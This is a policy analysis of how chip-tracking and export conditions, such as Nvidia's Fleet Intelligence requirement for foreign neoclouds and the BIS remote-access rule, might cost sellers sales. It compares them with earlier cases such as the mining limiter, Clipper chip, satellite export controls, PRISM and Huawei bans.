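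During a shortage, Nvidia is protected because it can sell a rejected chip to another buyer. Once supply caught up with demand, lost orders would reduce its revenue. Buyers would also have had more time by then to adapt their software to rival chips, so a governance feature that appeared harmless during the shortage could lose Nvidia more sales later.

### The 2021 mining limiter

Nvidia once restricted a product when AMD, its main American rival, did not. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many consumer graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards. AMD said it would not restrict mining.

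In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the mining limiter from the RTX 3060 in some set-ups. By August, independent mining software could recover about 70 percent of full speed on limited cards, and in May 2022 another program restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limiter.

Industry estimates of desktop graphics-card shipments show no collapse in Nvidia's share. These figures are rounded because later revisions changed some quarters by a few percentage points.

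| Period | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Second and third quarters of 2021 | Slightly over 80% | Slightly under 20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | About 80% | About 20% |
| First quarter of 2022 | About 75% | About 25% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | Almost 80% | About 20% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Over 85% | About 10% |

AMD did best in early 2022, a year after Nvidia's first card with a mining limiter appeared and months after miners had recovered much of the lost speed. If the limiter had driven miners to AMD, the shift should have come sooner. Nvidia's share then rose sharply as mining ended, but AMD was also reducing shipments because shops had too much stock.

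The shortage makes even the early quarters hard to interpret. Shops could sell almost every card from both companies, often far above the list price, so unit shares mostly reflected how many cards each could supply. AMD had to split its TSMC capacity between graphics chips, processors and the chips it supplied for game consoles, whereas Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's consumer cards. If a miner rejected a limited Nvidia card, a gamer would usually buy it. The figures also combine limited cards with older, unrestricted ones, and miners' demand rose and fell with the price of Ethereum.

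Nvidia also wanted to discourage the buyers who disliked the limiter, and most gamers lost nothing from it. A mandate on AI chips would apply to customers that Nvidia wants to keep. The limiter cut performance, so it resembles a usage limit more than a location check. A better test would compare the resale prices of limited and unlimited versions of the same card on the same day, since a shortage would affect both. The price difference would estimate how much miners would pay to avoid the restriction.

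## What have foreign buyers done when controls became a condition of purchase?

In November 2026, Nvidia imposed conditions, including tracking, on foreign neoclouds. Unlike the mining limiter, these conditions affected customers Nvidia presumably wants to keep. Most reported reactions concern the loss of Chinese customers, but one reseller with a hub in Malaysia said it would accept tracking if that helped it get chips. The evidence on tracking covers only a few days because Nvidia did not extend the requirement to every neocloud outside the United States until 30 November.

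### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as software for managing large numbers of chips. Nvidia announced it as an option in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service that Nvidia manages. According to the December announcement, the readings include power use, chip activity, memory traffic, temperature and errors. The customer can use them to find a failing part before it interrupts work on the servers.

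In May, Nvidia promoted its Fleet Intelligence tool as a way for customers to see all their chips in one place, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody had altered them (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). For export control, the tool's main function is to confirm a chip's identity and location. It also comes close to reporting workloads, since power use and activity give clues about what a chip is doing, and this is more than the June text of the Chip Security Act would require.

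The location check is fairly coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Nvidia supports attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself, only on its Blackwell and Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper chips. The check also does not identify who is renting the chip.

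By November 2026 the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. That is little more than 1 percent of the 7.7 million accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts Nvidia will ship this year. Large cloud companies have their own monitoring software and may have seen no need for Nvidia's, so the low figure doesn't prove that customers disliked being tracked. But it does mean the new requirement will make many neoclouds install a tool they had not chosen.

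### How the conditions tightened

Chinese companies had good reason to rent from foreign neoclouds. Since November 2023 they have needed a US licence to buy advanced chips, even for their subsidiaries abroad, a requirement BIS restated this May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian neocloud could therefore buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Beijing company that could not have bought them itself.

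Nvidia, its sellers and the US government restricted that business within a month, and Nvidia added tracking.

| Date | Who set the condition | What it demands | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 November | Nvidia | Enrolment in Fleet Intelligence | Southeast Asian clouds seeking partner status |
| Reported 3 November | Nvidia | At least 51% of services sold to non-Chinese companies | Cloud partners signing new contracts |
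| In force 19 November | BIS | A US licence | Suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and of most buyers in five countries |
| Reported 26 November | Sellers of Nvidia chips | No renting to Chinese companies | Neoclouds |
| Announced 30 November | Nvidia | Use of Fleet Intelligence | All neoclouds outside the United States |

Nvidia never published the cap on Chinese business. Sales staff and regional teams passed it on by word of mouth, according to five people who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Existing contracts could continue unchanged. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the cap when AFP asked, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied the limit.

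### The remote-access rule

Two weeks later, BIS went further with a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule contains two licence requirements, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains in detail.

One rule applies worldwide and requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is the speed score that BIS uses to classify chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A B300 scores about 54,000, going by Epoch AI's figure for its speed, so the threshold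 equals around 220 B300s, or 28 standard eight-chip servers.

That is a low limit for a large neocloud. A company with 10,000 B300s in one data centre would exceed it by renting just over 2 percent of them to Chinese companies, whereas Nvidia's cap would have allowed 49 percent. Splitting the work among several sites might not help, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work as a single system. The requirement also applies to later changes of use, so an owner could need a licence if it started renting to Chinese companies on this scale long after the sale.

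The second requirement covers advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not the buyer serves any Chinese companies. BIS chose these countries because it saw a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for one.

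Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

The BIS rule covers advanced accelerators from every US vendor, whereas Nvidia's cap and its tracking requirement bind only its own customers.

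Some sellers went further than the rule required. Two people told CNBC that sellers of Nvidia chips had refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the chips' capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A total ban is simpler for sellers, who would otherwise have to estimate how much computing each Chinese tenant would use.

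Nvidia announced the general tracking requirement on 30 November. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* linked the announcement to Huang's Senate appearance later that week. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites to check its products. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, list of chips or penalty for neoclouds that decline. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

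Nvidia's decision is some evidence that it expects to lose few sales over tracking. But the company was under heavy political pressure and may have been willing to lose some foreign customers to avoid harsher treatment from Congress.

### What buyers did

International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that resells Nvidia systems, set up a hub in Malaysia after gaining customers in the region. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, told CRN on the day of the announcement that if adopting Fleet Intelligence helped win approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". He complained that the new licences added a time-consuming layer of compliance for customers that had already passed background checks, and he worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

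Rudometkin's answer is useful because International Computer Concepts has sales at stake. But the company is an American reseller and would mostly install the tool on chips that other companies own. A Malaysian ministry might object to sending readings to Nvidia even if its supplier had no objection.

Other companies moved chips or computing capacity to new customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports, from CNBC's interviews, that sellers were offering thousands of B300s for resale within a week of the rule taking effect. Jack Duhamel, president of the GPU Mart marketplace, said the increase in resale offers came directly from the rule, and that one seller had told his company so. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The quantity was small for Nvidia, which ships about 21,000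 accelerators a day at its implied 2026 rate.

Neoclouds that kept their chips looked for new customers. Ronit Jain is chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Jain told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds serving Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity and were trying to rent it out in the United States and Western Europe, but would not name the neoclouds.

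This extra supply may have pushed prices down a little. Liquid Compute's index of B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The lower price was still 58 percent above the $4.55 of a year earlier. New orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. Nvidia's Colette Kress said on 17 November that she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply.

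Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia, so some orders there may have stopped without any decision by the buyer. A fall in Nvidia's sales in the region this winter would be poor evidence that customers had rejected its conditions.

Malaysia, which has a large data-centre industry, told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the US rule, while China threatened countermeasures. Malaysia's response is some evidence against the fear that foreign governments will ban chips with governance features. However, Malaysia had not yet had to decide about Fleet Intelligence, and it was still considering Huawei's chips for its national AI project.

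### The smugglers' price

Black-market prices show how much some buyers will pay when they cannot get Nvidia chips legally. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the price of a B300 system at $2.8 million in early November. By late November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The two figures may not be for identical systems, so the increase is uncertain.

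If the $3.4 million server contains the usual eight chips, each chip costs about $425,000. Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 to $32,000 and has less than a sixth of a B300's peak speed. The Chinese buyer therefore pays two to three times as much for Nvidia's chips as for Huawei's at the same peak speed. Part of the difference pays for the rest of the server, and Huawei's chips are also hard to get. Still, buyers who pay such prices evidently don't regard Huawei as an easy replacement.

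The mark-up also gives dishonest neoclouds a reason to oppose tracking. A company that bought a server at the US price and sold it in Shenzhen for $3.4 million would gain more than $2.7 million before paying middlemen. Some of this trade goes to other countries under US restrictions. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes an offer to Russian buyers, and a Shenzhen vendor said he sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

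If tracking works, Nvidia should lose sales to buyers who planned to resell the chips illegally. Those lost sales would count toward the commercial penalty, but preventing them is the purpose of the policy. Such buyers would also be more likely to complain about privacy than to admit why they wanted untracked chips, which makes customers' objections harder to judge.

### Dislike of tracking or loss of Chinese customers?

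Most of the reported disruption came before Nvidia announced its general tracking requirement, so that requirement cannot have caused it. The resold B300s and the search for American tenants both followed the remote-access rule. The quotation "It will definitely hurt business" in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) was about the earlier cap on Chinese customers. The narrower tracking condition for Southeast Asian partners could have deterred a few cloud providers, but the sellers who gave a reason blamed the remote-access rule.

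A neocloud can lose a large part of its income if its Chinese tenants have to leave, while installing Fleet Intelligence takes some staff time and reduces its privacy somewhat. Refusing the tool could cost much more than installing it. At the late-November rental price, a B300 in constant use earns about $1,200 a week before expenses. A neocloud that refused tracking and had to wait another 26 weeks for a comparable chip from another supplier would lose about $31,000 in rent, over three-quarters of the B300's price of about $40,000.

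This calculation explains why a commercial neocloud would probably accept the tool during a shortage. It is of little use for predicting how a government would respond when buying chips for its own use. A defence ministry earns no rent from its accelerators, and it may consider even a small risk of American surveillance worse than a delay of several months. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, so it will not provide direct evidence of how such ministries react.

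It could still provide a good test of how much commercial buyers dislike tracking, because Nvidia exempted neoclouds based in the United States. Researchers could compare changes in orders from American and foreign neoclouds. Suppose AMD's share of new orders rises from 5 to 9 percent among foreign neoclouds, and from 5 to 7 percent among American ones. The 2-point rise among the American companies probably reflects prices, supply or better AMD chips. Tracking could explain at most about 2 points of the 4-point rise among the foreign companies.

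The comparison would have to exclude neoclouds that served many Chinese companies, since losing those tenants could also change what the neoclouds buy. A neocloud in Norway or Japan with no Chinese business would be more informative than one in Malaysia. Orders placed now will take months to be delivered, so shipment data may not be very useful before the second half of 2027.

### Security terms in the Gulf

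Two Gulf companies had already accepted security conditions in return for chips. On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The department required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies and planned to monitor compliance.

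G42 had already made a larger concession. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relationships with American suppliers. G42 was therefore moving away from Huawei, the opposite of what the trade associations predict, although the US demanded much more than a location check.

At $40,000 a chip, the two approvals are worth up to $2.8 billion. Both companies have close ties to their governments, so they are a better guide to how a government might behave than an ordinary neocloud is. But the department's public statement did not say whether the requirements included software tracking, audits or only reports, and both companies wanted more computing power than Huawei could readily supply.

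### Does verification open new markets?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, including the six tracking companies that wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026, expect verification to raise sales by opening markets that the US government would otherwise close. This will happen only if fear of diversion is the government's main reason for refusing sales and verification is good enough to remove that fear. Nvidia must also have chips to spare, or it will only shift them from one customer to another.

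The Gulf approvals are the best evidence for the claim, since the US government attached conditions and allowed the sales. But it also had other reasons to approve them. The announcement came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, and both Gulf states had promised large investments in the United States. Nobody outside the government knows whether it would have refused the sales without the security terms.

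The US government has also opened markets without requiring verification. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not require chip tracking as a condition.

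The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries strengthens the supporters' argument, because many buyers there now need permission they did not need before. Rudometkin is willing to use Fleet Intelligence to get it. But so far BIS has offered the automatic exemption to American-owned buyers and has announced no similar exemption for buyers whose chips are tracked, so Rudometkin could install the tool and still wait just as long for a licence.

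Location checks also address only part of the government's concern. They can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese company is renting it. To win approval by addressing the whole concern, a neocloud would also have to give reliable information about its tenants. That would be more intrusive than a location check, and some tenants might leave because of it.

A newly opened market in Indonesia would add little to Nvidia's revenue while the shortage lasts. It could matter more in a few years, when Nvidia may need new buyers.

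Even the $2.8 billion in Gulf approvals equals only about 0.6 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is about $463 billion at the rate of its latest quarter. If verification had been the only reason for those approvals, an equal drop in sales to other customers would have cancelled the benefit. The benefit would be much larger if verification opened a market that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips every year.

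The tracking companies could sell their services under a mandate, but Nvidia's free tool could take much of that business, so they have a reason to argue for independent checks. Nvidia would benefit if BIS accepted Fleet Intelligence as proof of compliance, because customers would have another reason to manage their chips with its software. Resellers such as International Computer Concepts would gain from faster licences. The prediction may still be right, but the companies making it have not published a list of sales that the government refused and would have approved with tracking.

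BIS's licensing decisions in 2027 could provide better evidence. If BIS approved Malaysian neoclouds with Fleet Intelligence in four weeks and similar ones without it in four months, verification would be helping sales. If both groups waited equally long, or if BIS refused most of them, buyers would have accepted tracking and gained little in return.

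## How large were the losses in earlier cases of controlled or distrusted technology?

Buyers had years to react in several older disputes over controlled or distrusted technology, while Nvidia's foreign customers have had only days to react to its tracking requirement. Sellers' losses in the older disputes ranged from almost nothing to entire national markets. Industry groups usually forecast much larger losses than anyone later documented, although researchers rarely found a good way to separate losses caused by distrust from those caused by ordinary competition.

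### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left a copy of each chip's key with the government so that police and intelligence agencies could decrypt a suspect's calls. Nobody had to buy the chip. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an immediate backlash from technical experts, privacy groups and industry leaders, who worried about the chip's economic effects as well as its security.

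AT&T built the Clipper chip into a telephone security device, the TSD-3600E. A 1993 government document, later released and posted by the privacy group EPIC (1993), set out a plan to buy 9,000 AT&T devices for about $9 million. The government turned out to be the only major customer, and most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to computer scientist Matt Blaze in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

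Private buyers had other ways to protect their calls, and Blaze points out in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that expensive hardware was hard to justify as software encryption became practical. He blames the failure on both the high retail price and the government's copy of the keys, so it can't be used to measure how much buyers would have paid to avoid government access alone.

Blaze found a flaw in the system in 1994, which put an end to the chip. The administration then promoted schemes in which approved third parties would hold the keys, but abandoned those too by the end of the decade. Industry's fear of losing foreign growth is one of four explanations that *A Milestone in Encryption Control* finds in the literature, along with public knowledge of cryptography, legal challenges and opposition in Congress. Earlier researchers did little to establish how much each one mattered.

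The dollar forecasts mostly concerned a second policy, US limits on exporting strong encryption. The government classed encryption as a munition and generally gave easy approval only to products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Many American companies sold a weakened version abroad or stayed out of foreign markets.

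The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) collected the industry's estimates:

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible exposure in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion a year |
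| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible exposure in 2000, related computer systems | $30–60 billion a year |

The largest figure covers sales that the rules could affect, not sales that companies expected to lose. But a newspaper brief that DRG (1996) copied to a mailing list said that American companies "will lose" as much as 30 percent of $200 billion in computer sales. The known losses of $160 million were less than 0.1 percent of the $193 billion that the US information technology industry earned in 1993.

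Known losses probably understate the damage. A foreign customer who expected export licensing to be slow might never ask an American company for a bid, and one who did ask might choose a rival for several reasons without explaining them. What counts as a loss is also unclear. If a company rejects an office program because its encryption is weak, the seller loses the price of the whole program, though most buyers want it for other functions. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100.

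The losses were also uneven, so industry totals can hide large losses at specialist vendors. One American company reportedly lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell products with a stronger cipher to a foreign firm. The European division of another estimated that it had lost half its business with banks, defence companies, telecom operators and government agencies in Europe.

Foreign encryption products were available, but many were bad. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals for some of them and found dangerous weaknesses, such as a British product accepting keys one character long. The council did not think American security products were better on average, though large American vendors had better reputations for overall quality. Buyers of office software and operating systems had fewer good foreign alternatives than buyers of stand-alone encryption tools.

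The US government loosened its limits on encryption exports in stages starting in 1996. It first let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to keep the keys, but dropped that condition under pressure. In September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all limits on retail products, and it issued the rules in January 2000. The new policy appeared to satisfy the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). No one seems to have measured afterward what the limits had cost.

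### Communications satellites

Congress moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list in 1998, after two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed. The State Department administers the list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and from 1999 exporters needed the department's approval to sell a satellite or discuss many technical details with foreigners. The rules also covered foreign satellites that contained American parts, and they barred sales to China.

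The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. The trade association ITI expects Chinese chipmakers to use a similar label, "tracking-free".

American companies had led the satellite market, and everyone agrees that their share fell. The best-documented figures are in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), an official study based on satellite data and a mandatory survey of the US space industry. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, testified to a much larger fall, according to Satellite Today's *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites* (2009), and gave a somewhat smaller one in a report described by SatNews (2012).

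| Estimate | US share before | US share after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study, revenue from all satellites | 63% | 42% | 21 |
| Official study, commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 65% | 19 |
| Official study, only those in geostationary orbit | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| Aerospace Industries Association, 2009 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| Aerospace Industries Association, 2012 | 65% | As low as 30% | 35 |

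The official figures compare the mid-to-late 1990s with 2002–2006. The US share fell least for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. In the late 1990s, American manufacturers also built large fleets of low-orbit satellites for new telephone networks. Those orders raised the US share before the law changed and then stopped, so the geostationary figure better reflects foreign buyers' choices.

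The estimates of lost sales differ even more. The manufacturers' association put the loss at $21 billion. In the official survey, 202 companies and business units reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR from 2003 to 2006. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The surveyed companies sold about $13.6 billion of space products and services abroad in those four years. If their reports were accurate, they lost about 15 percent of the foreign sales they would otherwise have made, but little more than 1 percent of their total sales.

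The government denied less than 1 percent of the companies' licence applications. The companies blamed most of the lost sales on slow processing, which took more than three months on average for agreements to share technical help. They also spent $49 million a year on compliance, which burdened small suppliers most.

These companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame ITAR for contracts they might have lost anyway. Even at the time, Satellite Today (2000) said it might be impossible to tell how much of the decline in share came from stricter controls, although buyers clearly believed that American satellites had become harder to buy.

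Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the usual account exaggerates the harm from satellite export controls. The US share of satellite manufacturing revenue recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The technology crash of the early 2000s had bankrupted major American satellite companies, and Europe and China had their own military and economic reasons to build space industries. Thales had dropped its ITAR-free line by 2013. Its best-selling model turned out to contain American parts for which suppliers had failed to get export licences.

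Timing also weakens the case that ITAR caused the fall in the US share. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order, so many satellites launched in 1999–2001 had been ordered under the old rules. The first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005, so competition from ITAR-free satellites cannot explain the fall before then, though delays and paperwork under ITAR might have contributed.

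According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the revenue data behind Hoffner's recovery figure include government satellites as well as commercial ones. A few expensive American military satellites launched in 2013 could therefore have raised the US share even if no foreign customers had returned.

The clearest loss was in China. The Space Review found that after 1999 Chinese operators chose no satellites subject to US export rules and bought European ones instead. Buyers elsewhere also had a reason to avoid American parts, because a Chinese rocket could launch a satellite without them.

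Congress allowed the government to move commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, which it did in November 2014, but the ban on sales to China remained. A second official survey, covering 2009–2012, had put lost foreign sales at $988 million to $2 billion, according to Hoffner. About a fifth of respondents said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products.

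### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies through a programme called PRISM. The disclosure gave foreign customers reason to think that renting computing from an American cloud company could expose their data.

In August 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank separate from the trade association ITI, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion by 2016 (ITIF, 2013). In *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, Castro (2013) calculated the losses by multiplying the expected size of the foreign market by the share that American companies would lose. For 2016, Castro expected a foreign market of $113.9 billion, of which American companies would hold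 75 percent without the disclosures. A fall to 65 percent would cost them $11.4 billion that year, and a fall to 55 percent would cost them $22.8 billion.

The evidence for the assumed losses of 10 and 20 points was weak. In a survey of members of an industry group, 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 percent said they would be less likely to use one. But a company can cancel one project and keep buying from American providers, and it may not act on what it tells a survey. Castro also mentioned a Swiss hosting company whose revenue had risen 45 percent in a month, but a small company can grow that fast without taking much business from the market leaders.

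*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, by the market research firm Forrester, raised the estimate of possible losses to $180 billion, or a quarter of all IT service providers' revenue. Forrester said losses would reach that level only if customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

In 2014 Forrester surveyed more than 3,000 businesses and sharply reduced its estimate of what government spying would cost US technology vendors. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) put the cloud companies' loss at just over $500 million for 2014–2016, about one-fortieth of ITIF's lowest figure. The estimated total loss was still $47 billion, most of it suffered by traditional outsourcing companies, which run customers' computer systems for them. These figures are more reliable than the 2013 guesses, but they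 are partly a forecast because Forrester did the survey before most of the period had passed.

Stated distrust was also more common than lost business in the survey. *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) reports that more than half of respondents did not trust American outsourcers with sensitive information, yet only 26 percent of businesses outside the United States had stopped or reduced their spending on internet-based services from American firms. Thirty-four percent gave fear of surveillance as the reason. If that means 34 percent of those who cut spending, only about 9 percent of all the businesses did so because of surveillance. Others wanted to support local companies or had to obey rules about where they stored data.

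Many customers protected themselves without leaving. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reports that more than 90 percent of those surveyed said the leak had led to more use of encryption. Cloud companies also opened more data centres abroad. Microsoft had Deutsche Telekom operate one of its German data centres, an arrangement that a Gartner analyst told CIO was the most extreme of its kind. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018, as it prepared to open ordinary data centres there.

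American cloud companies grew quickly. Amazon Web Services, the largest, earned $7.9 billion in 2015 and $12.2 billion in 2016, according to CRN's *King Of The Cloud*. Growth alone does not refute ITIF, in whose lower estimate American companies' foreign revenue also rose, but more slowly than it would have without the disclosures. Market share is a better test, and the research firm IDC found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM increased their combined share of Western European cloud infrastructure revenue by a third, to 40 percent in 2015.

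European providers did not catch up later either. Their share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then held steady, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70 percent. The disclosures may still have reduced these three companies' sales, as the Gartner analyst believed the cloud would have grown faster in Europe without these worries.

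ITIF (2015) argued that total losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because the damage had spread beyond cloud computing to the whole American technology industry. That could be consistent with Forrester's $47 billion figure, but it does not show that the original cloud forecast was right.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, may have suffered more in China. Its orders there fell by 18 percent in the quarter it reported in November 2013. But Fortune (2013) reported that they also fell by 18 percent in India and Mexico, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. Something other than Chinese distrust was therefore hurting its sales. According to TahawulTech, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, said that surveillance fears were a factor in China but probably not the main one across emerging markets.

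By the quarter reported in August 2014, Cisco's business was shrinking faster in China (23 percent) than in Brazil (13 percent), according to Telecom Ramblings' *Cisco Under Siege* (2014). Chinese buyers could choose Huawei's equipment, and their government had reason to retaliate for US limits on Huawei. Reuters later reported that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. As with Nvidia's H20, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of distrust from that of Beijing's support for local suppliers.

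Cloud sales recovered, if they ever suffered much, even though the US government never ended the foreign surveillance that worried these customers. A 2015 law stopped the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, but the government kept its power to obtain foreigners' data from American companies.

### Huawei's telecom equipment

Huawei's experience as a seller was different because governments made many of the decisions. Officials in the United States and allied countries feared that China could order the company to spy on or disrupt telephone networks. Huawei said it would not, and no government has published technical proof of a deliberate backdoor in its equipment.

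Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Britain and Sweden followed in 2020. Canada announced a ban in 2022. Operators in these countries could buy comparable equipment from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland, but replacing the Huawei equipment they already had was expensive. The British government estimated that its decisions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

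Britain had first tried inspecting Huawei's equipment and software. From 2010, specialists did this at a centre in Banbury, supervised by British intelligence officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. It did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference. In January 2020 the government still planned to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks.

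In May 2020, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer check Huawei equipment containing unfamiliar replacement chips. In July, they banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. A decade of inspection had helped Huawei keep selling, but it did not prevent a ban once the supply of parts and the politics changed.

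Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted in June 2019 that American restrictions would reduce revenue by $30 billion over two years, leaving about $100 billion in each of 2019 and 2020. Huawei's revenue was about $123 billion in 2019 and $137 billion in 2020. It fell to about $100 billion in 2021, mainly because US export controls had cut off chips for its phones and it had sold its Honor phone business.

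Huawei's sales to telecom operators are a better measure of the effect of the network bans. Huawei reported sales of 297 billion yuan to operators in 2019, 303 billion in 2020 and 282 billion in 2021, a fall of 5 percent over two years. China's rapid construction of 5G networks supported that total and hid losses abroad. The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei's share of telecom equipment revenue outside China fell from about 20 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2021.

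The fall was gradual partly because governments gave operators years to replace equipment, and Huawei had sold little to the large American operators even before the bans. It also kept customers in much of Africa, Latin America and the Gulf, where price often mattered more than American warnings. Brazil let operators use Huawei equipment in ordinary 5G networks but required a separate, more secure network for the federal government.

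The bans in Western countries remain largely in place, so Huawei has not recovered those markets.

### Which cases resemble location checks?

The cases differ in what buyers could purchase instead, who made the decision and what an outsider could do.

| Case | Comparable alternative | Who decided | What the outsider gained, or buyers feared it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, including software | Buyers | Access to the content of calls |
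| Encryption export limits | Some, of uneven quality | The US government, then buyers | Easier reading of weakly protected messages |
| Satellites | Yes, from Europe | The US government, then buyers | Control over resale, launches and technical help |
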